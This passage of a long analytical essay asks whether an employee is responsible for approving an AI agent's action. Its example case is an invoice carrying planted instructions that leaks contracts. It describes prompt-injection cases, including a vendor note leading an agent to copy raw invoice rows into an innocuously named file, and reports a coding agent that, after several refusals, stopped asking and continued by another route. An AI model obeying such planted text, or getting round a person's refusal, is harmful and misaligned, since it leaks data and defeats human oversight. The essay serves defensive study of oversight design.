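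These mock jurors had at least a bachelor's degree and decided alone after reading a paragraph of text, without the witnesses and deliberation of a real trial. None of the four stories included an employer or an agent that an attacker had tricked. In one, however, a man had posted fake recordings of a woman's voice, and an unknown scammer used a recording to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. Participants could not assign fault to the scammer, and they put roughly 80% of it on the man who made the recordings, though he knew nothing of the scam. A company that cannot find its attacker may similarly divide the blame among its own staff.

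### How responsible people feel for an action they approve

People who supervise an AI system also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), by Faas, Uth and colleagues, 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

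Participants with a single available action felt less responsible for the crash than those in any other group, and felt that they had contributed less to it and understood less. There was no significant difference between having two, four or six actions. Participants with one action made better choices in the first nine emergencies because the AI always left the correct action available. They also decided faster. Participants could always reject every available action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

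Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between groups. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgements of the AI system did not change, but their results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

A permission prompt is most like the version with one action, because the clerk can only accept or refuse what the agent proposes. A clerk may therefore feel little responsibility for an approval that a manager later treats as the clerk's own decision. The study cannot confirm this, since the participants were novices facing no real consequences and nobody else judged them. It is also evidence only about what people feel, and whether the clerk is less responsible depends on what the prompt allowed the clerk to know and prevent.

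### How knowing the outcome changes the judgement

Everyone who judges the clerk will already know that the contracts leaked. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of its probability. Students read short accounts of real events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chance of four possible outcomes. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, compared with 57.2% among those Fischhoff had told that the British won. Across all events and outcomes, hearing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

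Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed important to them. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after defeats. After a leak, an investigator may likewise see a vague prompt as a warning, even though the clerk had approved many vague prompts that proved harmless.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average, an increase not significantly smaller than in the first experiment. In the third, students guessed what others who did not know the outcome had answered, and overestimated by 8.7 points. An investigator faces much the same task when asking what a careful clerk would have foreseen, and trying to disregard the leak may not help much.

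FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failed ones. The successful attempt, with 890 participants, repeated the second experiment, which is more relevant here. The size of the effect remains uncertain.

People can rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly. This is called outcome bias, and it differs from hindsight bias, which concerns how foreseeable the outcome was. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, yet they rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it had turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first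 experiment with 692 online participants, up from 20 in the original, and found the same bias.

The clerk had approved sixty other prompts that day. If the clerk gave them all the same attention, the 61st decision was no worse than the rest, but it is the only one anybody will investigate. The size of the loss may matter too. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found that blame for the user of an AI system depended mainly on how harmful the decision seemed. A clerk who unknowingly sent out forty contracts might therefore receive more blame than one who unknowingly sent two.

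Taking the outcome into account is sometimes reasonable. The students in Baron and Hershey's study lacked the usual reason to do so, because they already knew everything relevant to the decision. Investigators rarely know that much, so a leak gives them a good reason to check whether the clerk overlooked something. The company should also raise its estimate of how often malicious invoices arrive. But neither step justifies assuming that the clerk could have known this invoice was malicious.

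## What security research found about blaming users

A common saying in computer security is that users are the weakest link. Researchers in usable security, the field that studies whether people can in practice do what security measures ask of them, have disputed it since the 1990s. Their case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Much insecure behaviour is a reasonable response to demands that conflict with people's jobs.
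2. Training changes behaviour less than its advocates assume.
3. Designers should therefore build systems that stay secure when people behave in ordinary ways.

Even if employees are acting reasonably and training does little, redesign might do no better. The argument also needs evidence that changing the system works where training fails.

### Security rules that conflict with the job

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, asked why employees broke password rules. They collected 139 replies to a web questionnaire, about half from one technology company and the rest from organisations around the world. They then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm, and built their categories from the answers instead of testing a hypothesis.

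Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may be higher. One employee explained that he had to change his password every month and could not remember it without writing it down. Others met the requirement by keeping one word and changing the number at the end, but these passwords were easy to confuse, so people wrote them down too. The required changes were meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but they made passwords easier to steal because they led employees to write them down.

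Other rules conflicted with the way people worked. The technology company required individual passwords for shared team work, while one department of the construction firm imposed group passwords on personal information such as email. Staff objected in both places. The technology company wanted individual passwords partly so that its logs would show who had done what. Most users had never considered that anyone might track them. The only user who had considered it used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions, so that if anything went wrong "they get it in the neck, not you".

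Adams and Sasse found that most users took care when they saw a reason to. But security departments told them little, following the military principle that people should know only what they need to, and users filled the gaps with guesses. One thought his wife's maiden name was a safe password because a stranger was unlikely to guess it. Although the paper is one of the best known against blaming users, it recommended more training about the threats as well as security mechanisms designed around people's work.

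*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) gives a general account of the conflict between security and work. It draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policy. It concludes that employees weigh the benefits of complying against the drawbacks and will make only a limited amount of effort, which managers should budget as they would money. Slides in SoS-VO's *Designing for the Human Element in Security* add that the burden an employee perceives matters more than any measurable burden, and that it builds up from task to task. A new rule can therefore make employees less likely to follow an old one. In the invoice case, sixty harmless prompts would have used up some of the effort that the clerk needed for the 61st.

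Seventeen interviews can suggest such a mechanism but not measure it. *Comply or die is dead*, a larger analysis of the reasons 126 employees gave for breaking policy, also found a perceived conflict between security and productive work. All of this evidence comes from people explaining their own conduct, and they may prefer explanations that excuse them.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, relied on arithmetic instead. He put yearly phishing losses in the United States at $60 million and the number of adults online at 180 million, which makes an average loss of 33 cents each. He then supposed that everyone spent one minute a day checking web addresses, and valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage:

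180 million × (365 ÷ 60) hours × $14.50 ≈ $15.9 billion a year

Following the advice would cost about 265 times as much as the crime. Herley concluded that users who ignore the advice are behaving rationally, and that security experts, not users, need educating about the risks. Adams and Sasse also thought users were not lazy, but they believed companies told users too little, whereas Herley thought users already had more advice than anyone could follow.

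Herley's figures describe private individuals, whose banks usually refund them, at a time when many people were taking some precautions. Losses might rise if everyone stopped. In a company, one mistake can cost far more than 33 cents, so his general test is more useful there: advice is worth following only if the effort costs less than the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

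Suppose the clerk in the invoice case spent ten seconds checking each of 61 prompts a day, and an hour of the clerk's time costs the company $30. Over 220 working days, the checks would cost about $1,100. If a leak would cost $1 million, the checks would pay for themselves by lowering the yearly chance of a leak by just over a tenth of a percentage point. The company could reasonably ask for that much care if the prompts were more informative. The prompt in this case was so vague that a longer look would have achieved almost nothing, so the clerk was right not to bother.

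Badly designed rules therefore explain many shortcuts, but not all. The employee who borrowed colleagues' passwords did so to escape blame, not because a rule was badly designed.

### What the phishing trials measured

Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a teaching page to anyone who falls for one, which the industry calls embedded training. Two large randomised trials compared staff who saw such a page with staff who did not. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a trial at a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses one at UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system.

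| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Duration | 15 months, 2019–2020 | 8 monthly rounds, 2023 |
| Fake emails per person | 8 | 8 |
| Staff who clicked at least once | 32% | 56% |
| Result of training | 2,730 dangerous actions, against 2,155 without training | Failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower |

Lain and colleagues counted a dangerous action when someone went beyond clicking, for example by entering a password or enabling macros in an attached document. The half of the staff assigned to training took 27% more of these actions than the other half. The company did not require anyone to read the training page. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, which may explain the difference. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited answered in full, so this explanation is tentative.

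The hospital trial tested four kinds of teaching page, some general and some about the email that had fooled the reader, some static and some with questions. Taken together, the pages made staff 9.5% less likely to fail, the 1.7-point difference in the table. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Christian Dameff, one of the researchers, concluded in the slides of *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (2025) that "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" A manager who compares two departments' click rates learns little about how careful their staff are unless both departments received equally persuasive emails.

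Few staff received much training. Only those who clicked saw a training page, and more than half of these sessions ended within ten seconds. Staff completed 24% of them. Ho and colleagues also examined the hospital's compulsory yearly course and found that staff who had finished it recently failed about as often as those who had taken it long before. This correlation is weaker evidence than the trial because nobody assigned the course dates at random.

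A small improvement has even less value when an attacker needs only one success. Suppose 10% of untrained staff click on a certain email and training lowers this to 8.3%. If the attacker sends it to 100 people who decide independently, training lowers the chance of at least one click only from 99.997% to 99.98%, although it leaves the company with about a sixth fewer accounts to clean up.

### Evidence in favour of training

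In the hospital trial, staff who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received one but didn't finish it. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues reply that finishing a static page brought no such benefit. That is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because answering a series of questions takes more commitment than scrolling to a button.

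*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger fall in susceptibility, 52% within six to eight months among more than 1,300 employees. New staff, who made up under 10% of the workforce during hiring periods, fell for about a quarter of the successful attacks, which suggests that newcomers have something to learn. But weaker emails or holidays can also cause a fall over time, and the paper acknowledges that its design reduced such influences without eliminating them. The trials with untrained groups better show what training itself achieves.

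The content of the teaching page shown after someone clicks on a fake phishing email may affect whether they click again. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 fake phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Those who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, against 9% for the others. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but the click and the page that followed it still made another click between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely. Pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or that urged people to report, largely removed this effect, whereas pages that marked the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. Everyone who clicked saw some page, so the study cannot separate the effect of the page from that of the click.

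Some employees consistently click more than others, which is the best evidence for the "weakest link" view, but this does not show that they are careless. Hydari and colleagues mention high-pressure roles and lower technical skill as possible reasons. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, the most vulnerable employees were those who used one specialised program for repetitive work, such as staff in the company's shops. If a job makes people vulnerable, the next person to hold it will be vulnerable too.

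### Where one phishing click can go wrong

Lorrie Cranor, a usable-security researcher, published *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* in 2008 to help designers identify how a security task that relies on a person might fail. The designer identifies the task and asks whether software could do it. If a person must do it, the designer examines each stage between the delivery of a message meant to guide that person, such as a warning or a training course, and the person's action. The designer then tries to remove the likely failures and repeats the process.

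Consider an employee who receives a false notice about vacation policy. The mail program has placed a line above it warning that the message looks suspicious, and the employee clicks anyway. Cranor's framework divides that one click into several possible failures:

| Part of the framework | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Communication | The warning gave no reason and suggested no action |
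| Interference | The phone's small screen hid the warning |
| Noticing and reading | The employee looked straight at the text about vacation |
| Understanding | The employee thought "suspicious" meant unwanted advertising |
| Remembering and applying | Last year's course used fake bank emails, and this one seemed to come from personnel |
| Beliefs and motivation | Earlier warnings had all appeared on genuine messages |
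| Capabilities | The phone offered no way to inspect the link |
| Behaviour | The employee meant to report the message and tapped the link by mistake |

Each failure needs a different fix. Rewording the warning would help an employee who misunderstood it but not one who never saw it, and only fewer false alarms would help one who had stopped believing it. A report that says "the employee clicked on a phishing link" records the behaviour but not what led to it. It also leaves out Cranor's first question, whether the task should have been left to a person at all. Help Net Security's *Why I'm done calling humans the weakest link* pursues that question by asking why the email filter and the other technical controls let the message through.

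Security measures have users other than the employee at the desk. In *Users Are Not Stupid*, Julie Haney of NIST lists eight common mistakes in security, the first of which is failing to identify everyone who has to use a measure. One of her examples is a developer who complains that cryptographic software doesn't come with what developers need to use it correctly. The administrator in the invoice case was also a user. If the system offered a ready-made role that could read the whole drive, and a narrow role took an afternoon to build, some of the reasons for excusing the clerk also apply to the administrator.

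### Whether redesign works better than training

The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Security Design*, a 2016 essay on his site Schneier on Security, that the industry should stop trying to fix the user. He wrote that companies had spent two decades teaching people that links are there to click and could not now train them not to. He wanted security that works whatever people do. His examples, which already existed, were automatic updates and documents that open in an isolated environment, where a malicious one can do little harm.

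One reader replied that companies would still have to warn staff about calls claiming that the chief executive wants money wired. This is a sound objection to the strongest version of Schneier's view. Isolation can contain a malicious program, but a payment is supposed to leave the company, so somebody has to judge whether the request is genuine. Design can still make that judgement easier or limit the loss, for instance by requiring a second person to approve large payments.

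The case against blaming users depends on comparing training with design changes, and the trial by Lain and colleagues tested both on the same staff. The third of participants who saw no warnings on the fake emails committed 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 among those who saw a short warning and 893 among those who saw a detailed one. The extra detail made no significant difference. Warnings prevented about two thirds of the dangerous actions, while the teaching page was associated with an increase.

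This seems to contradict Schneier, who dismissed warnings because people learn that they are meaningless. False alarms can explain the difference. Herley found no evidence that a browser's certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm, and regarded practically all such warnings as false alarms. In the trial, the company placed its new warnings only on fake phishing emails, so all of them were correct. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that this may have taught staff to trust the warnings. In ordinary use, some genuine emails would also carry warnings, and the benefit would probably be smaller.

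### Deterrence

The phishing trials don't show whether employees would take more care if mistakes had consequences. The hospital had assured its staff that their results would not affect their employment. According to Kürtz's summary of deterrence theory, punishment reduces unwanted behaviour more when people expect it to be severe, likely and quick. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta tested part of this in 2009 with a survey of 269 computer users at eight companies. Users who expected severe punishment expressed less intention to misuse company systems, and severity had more effect than likelihood.

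That survey concerned deliberate misuse. Somebody who thinks an email is genuine doesn't know they are breaking a rule, so a threat can help only by making people more careful with all their email, which it may do to some extent. According to Ho and colleagues, a later trial by Lain's group found that training brought small improvements, but no more than emails that only warned staff of consequences for failing again. Ho and colleagues interpret this as evidence that training works mainly as a reminder. The result is equally consistent with deterrence, since the emails contained both a reminder and a threat.

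That trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), also found that rewards did not help and that teaching people later, when they were under less time pressure, worked as well as teaching them immediately. Threatening employees may harm a company in other ways, because employees who fear punishment have a reason to hide mistakes.

### Employees as a line of defence

*Human-Centered Cybersecurity Revisited*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that both restricting users and designing around their weaknesses treat people as a problem. It proposes studying success as well. After a phishing attack, investigators should ask why most recipients did not click and what led some of them to report it. They could compare those who reported it with those who did not, and look for differences that a company could spread to other employees.

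The best evidence for this view comes from the same trial that found training harmful. Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and 4,260 participants used it at least once. About 10% of the reports on the fake emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Staff were right in 68% of their reports, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct, and they kept reporting throughout the 15 months. During the last five months, staff made 918 reports of real phishing, which came from 252 campaigns totalling 28,830 emails. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving specialists about one and a half a day to handle.

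Employees who are unreliable individually can still be good at detecting attacks as a group, because the company needs only one prompt report to start removing an email from every inbox. The researchers estimated that if an attacker targeted 100 people, one of them would very probably report the email within five minutes. This advantage depends on many people seeing the same message. The trial imitated mass campaigns, whereas a carefully written email to one finance clerk can be reported only by that clerk.

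### What "human element" figures count

People who call users the weakest link often quote the "human element" figure from the *Data Breach Investigations Report*, published yearly by the telecommunications company Verizon. The 2023 edition put it at 74% of breaches, counting those that involved a mistake, deliberate misuse of access, a stolen password or the deception of a person. In 2024 Verizon stopped counting malicious misuse by insiders and reported 68%. The 2025 figure was about 60%, but neither of these later figures is directly comparable with the one from 2023.

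None of these categories establishes fault, because a count of incidents doesn't measure what others could fairly have expected of the people involved. A criminal may have taken the password from another company's database. An administrator may have made the mistake by misconfiguring a server, though readers tend to picture someone clicking on a link. The deceived person may have received an email that would have fooled a third of the staff.

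The figure also cannot show that people are weaker than the technology. A breach usually has several causes, so someone could count the same breaches as failures of access control and get a high percentage too. And a breach report leaves out the attacks that employees stopped.

Agents make the "human element" category even harder to interpret. If the agent in the invoice case had sent the contracts without asking, an analyst might have recorded an attack on software. Because it asked, the leak involves a person who approved sending them. Adding an uninformative prompt can therefore move a breach into this category without giving anyone a better chance of preventing it.

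### Which findings apply to AI agents

Findings about limited effort apply to employees who supervise agents, because approving requests competes with their other work, just as following password rules did. The lesson about false alarms also applies, since employees will soon learn nothing from a warning that appears on every action. Dameff's remark about lures applies to agents too, because a vendor's claim that its agent resists 99% of injections depends on which injections the testers wrote, and an attacker who can keep sending invoices needs only one to work. Agents may be more vulnerable than a workforce in this respect, because employees differ from one another, while copies of the same model in the same harness are likely to be manipulated by the same text.

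Other findings depend on human memory and attention. Staff wrote passwords down because they could not remember them, but software can store a separate key for every system. Herley's calculation changes too, since a program can quickly compare every outgoing address with a list, while a clerk who did so would have no time for other work. The phishing trials are almost no guide to training a model, because employees closed the teaching page within seconds, whereas a developer's training alters the model itself and can reach every customer in one release.

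Kürtz proposes a closer parallel, in which each influence on employees has a counterpart in an agent. An employee's role corresponds to the agent's standing instructions, and a company's culture to the values the model learns in training. Just as people avoid inconvenient security measures, an agent might use a malicious web page that is easy to read instead of a genuine one behind a login. The prediction is plausible, but Kürtz offers the parallel as a research programme and reports no experiment.

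Companies could lose the benefit of staff reports. If only the agent reads the invoices, no employee will notice a strange one and report it. The agent or its harness would have to raise the alarm, but an agent that has accepted the attacker's instructions is poorly placed to do so.

Deterrence is most useful when a person makes a deliberate choice. The clerk did not knowingly approve a leak, so the threat of punishment could at most have slowed every approval. The administrator chose the role deliberately, so that decision is closer to the ones deterrence researchers have studied. Even so, a system that offered the narrow role by default would protect the contracts whether or not the administrator feared punishment.

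## Whether approving an agent's action makes the employee responsible

After the leak in the invoice case, the company's log shows that the clerk clicked "approve". A manager may argue that the employee approved the action, so the employee is responsible for it. The approval was indeed a cause of the leak, and answering the agent's prompts was part of the clerk's job. But the manager usually means something stronger, that the leak was the clerk's fault. The argument supports that conclusion only with four further premises:

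1. The prompt showed what would happen.
2. The clerk was able to judge whether it should happen.
3. The clerk had time to judge it.
4. The clerk could refuse at a reasonable cost.

If one of these is false, a careful person might have clicked "approve" too.

Long before AI agents existed, researchers doubted that people read and understand what they approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of this work. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues reported that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions an app requested at installation. Browser warnings worked better in some cases, and a large 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt found that their effect depended strongly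 on their design. Later research described habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a message they see repeatedly.

### Whether the prompt shows what will happen

An agent's request can be harder to judge than an app permission, because the reason to refuse may be something the agent did earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

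The researchers asked 80 volunteers to answer 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
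| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The clerk's prompt, "send reconciliation report", was of the first kind, and people shown that kind approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from arranging it better could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each prompt. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. On average, half of the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe, and a clerk who sees one unsafe request in a thousand has much less reason to be suspicious.

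Hossain and colleagues cite work by Yang Wang on "approval laundering", in which the harness executes a different action from the one the user approved. In such a case the user did not approve what was executed, so an investigator needs a record of both the approval prompt and the executed command.

### Whether the employee can judge the request

A complete prompt helps only if the reader can evaluate it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total charges, but the agent's version ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not have revealed the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund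 would have, because the balance would not have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory check, but in 23 cases their extra checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five others they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise it. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a second question asking "Are you sure?" would probably have changed little.

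Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that giving the user final approval is not enough to establish meaningful human responsibility. Their participants judged finished code rather than permission prompts, and the share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the study does not establish a general failure rate. It does show that people can check an agent's work, feel sure of it and still miss defects.

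People do even worse when they have no reason to suspect the agent itself. Li, Dai and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2026) had 303 participants do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident they could notice AI risks.

The two studies' findings on expertise differ. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but in some of Li and colleagues' scenarios technical experts were more susceptible than others, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Expertise probably helps when it concerns the thing that has gone wrong. The purchasing clerk knows which outside firms the department deals with, and might well have recognised a strange address if the prompt had shown one.

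Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for human oversight in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They studied "dark patterns", page designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a consent box ticked in advance. Their 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and eight while watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses web pages. They could stop the recording, and letting it continue counted as approval.

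Watching the agent made people more likely to avoid ten of the sixteen dark patterns than they were when working alone. For harmful default settings, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Nobody fell for four of the patterns in either condition, and more people fell for two others when supervising. But participants said they had noticed no manipulation 66% of the time while supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. They looked mainly at what the agent had selected, and one said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones."

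Many of them avoided harm by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. A supervisor can therefore protect a company without understanding the danger, which is a good reason to keep people involved. But it also means that a supervisor who lets an action proceed may never have considered what was wrong with it.

### Anthropic's test of a planted dangerous command

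Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports a much larger experiment. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the command, because only the text had changed.

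The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the second model that can judge actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts allow a full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers caught six of those. Adding routine human approval after the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

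The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The clerk in the invoice case was answering a 61st prompt, by which point the testers' rate had already dropped.

These results warrant caution, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product and used them to justify making it the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Anthropic does not say whether testers who had seen 50 prompts differed in other ways from those who had seen few. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than a misleading request to send a report.

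In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic had reported earlier. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. By comparison, when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and many rejections presumably concern quality, not safety, but users evidently read some of what the software shows them.

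Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports these figures for mid-2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.
- 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
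- 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Actions that the user had not explicitly requested caused serious harm, at the level of deleting rows from a live database or worse, in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample contained only flagged sessions, so these percentages are not rates of harm for all users.

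Some arithmetic shows what the experimental rates would mean for a company. Suppose its staff answer 25,000 prompts a year, a little less than two people with the clerk's workload would, and 25 of the requests are dangerous:

Stopped by people: 25 × 0.136 ≈ 3

Stopped by the classifier: 25 × 0.89 ≈ 22

About 22 dangerous actions a year would get past the people and about three would get past the classifier. The classifier would also block about 100 harmless actions a year if it blocked them at the same 0.4% rate as in Anthropic's earlier test on its own staff's work. If each dangerous action has an 11% chance of getting past the classifier, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does during the year is about 95%. A company that could not survive one leak needs to give the agent a narrower role, whether people or the classifier reviews its actions.

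The 13.6% figure also bears on the clerk's fault, which depends on what others could fairly expect. If six in seven paid testers approve an openly dangerous command, a clerk who approves a vague and apparently routine one is not unusually careless. Common conduct can still be negligent where people could easily do better, as when most drivers on a road are speeding. Those drivers can slow down, but it is less clear that an employee can stay attentive through dozens of similar prompts by deciding to.

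### Time and repetition

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several descriptions of their habits:

| Habit | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
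| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true figures are probably worse. About 77% of respondents said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. An attacker therefore benefits if the request looks expected and minor, as "send reconciliation report" did.

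Interviewees gave practical reasons for skimming. One said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using a faster tool. Another said that with three hours to deliver some work, they would read nothing and test the result afterwards. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired or facing a deadline. The same warning applies to an investigator who finds sixty earlier approvals in the log and concludes that the clerk was willing to let the agent send anything.

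Knowing about past incidents does not seem to make people check an agent's actions more carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, gave such approvals more often than developers who knew of none. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The survey does not support the idea that a reminder about past incidents would have made the clerk more careful.

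In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared each reviewer's early and late decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, and the typical submission did not get smaller. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these results better than the possibility that reviewers had correctly learned that agents' code was good enough to need less scrutiny. One reason is that submissions were also waiting longer in the queue.

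Attention may recover after a visible failure, but perhaps only briefly. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task the agent had obviously failed. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the result needs to be replicated.

Reading 61 requests carefully would also take about 34 minutes of the clerk's working day, if each took the 33 seconds people needed with the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues. If the clerk's other duties already fill the day, the employer has asked for a review without allowing time for it.

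### Setting rules in advance

If repeated questions tire people, letting them decide in advance might help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, including reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

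One group approved each action individually. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| Design | Approval rate when asked about an action beyond the task | Such actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|
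| Approval of every action | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Review by a model first | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Rules written by the user | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The participants who wrote rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then mostly approved the agent's requests. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, so an employee's claim to have felt in control is poor evidence that they were in control.

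Yan's study can't establish why the people who wrote rules approved more. They saw prompts only for actions their rules had not covered, and the simulation put no real money or data at risk. The approvals were also not all mistakes, since some people may have wanted the lounge pass.

### What refusing costs

None of these experiments varied the consequences of refusing, so there is less evidence on this premise. Claude Code's users reject many plans, which shows that refusal is a real option for people directing their own work. But a clerk who refuses to let the agent send a month-end report may have to prepare it by hand and explain the delay. If the prompt offers only "approve" and "refuse", with no way to see more detail or ask a colleague, the clerk must either accept an unexplained risk or lose time.

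Refusal may also fail to prevent the action. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee could not tell whether this went against the refusals. An agent that looks for another way may be doing what its designers intended, since a safer method often exists. But if the agent would have sent the contracts through an unguarded channel after the clerk refused, the clerk's approval did not determine whether they were sent.

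### When an approval does carry responsibility

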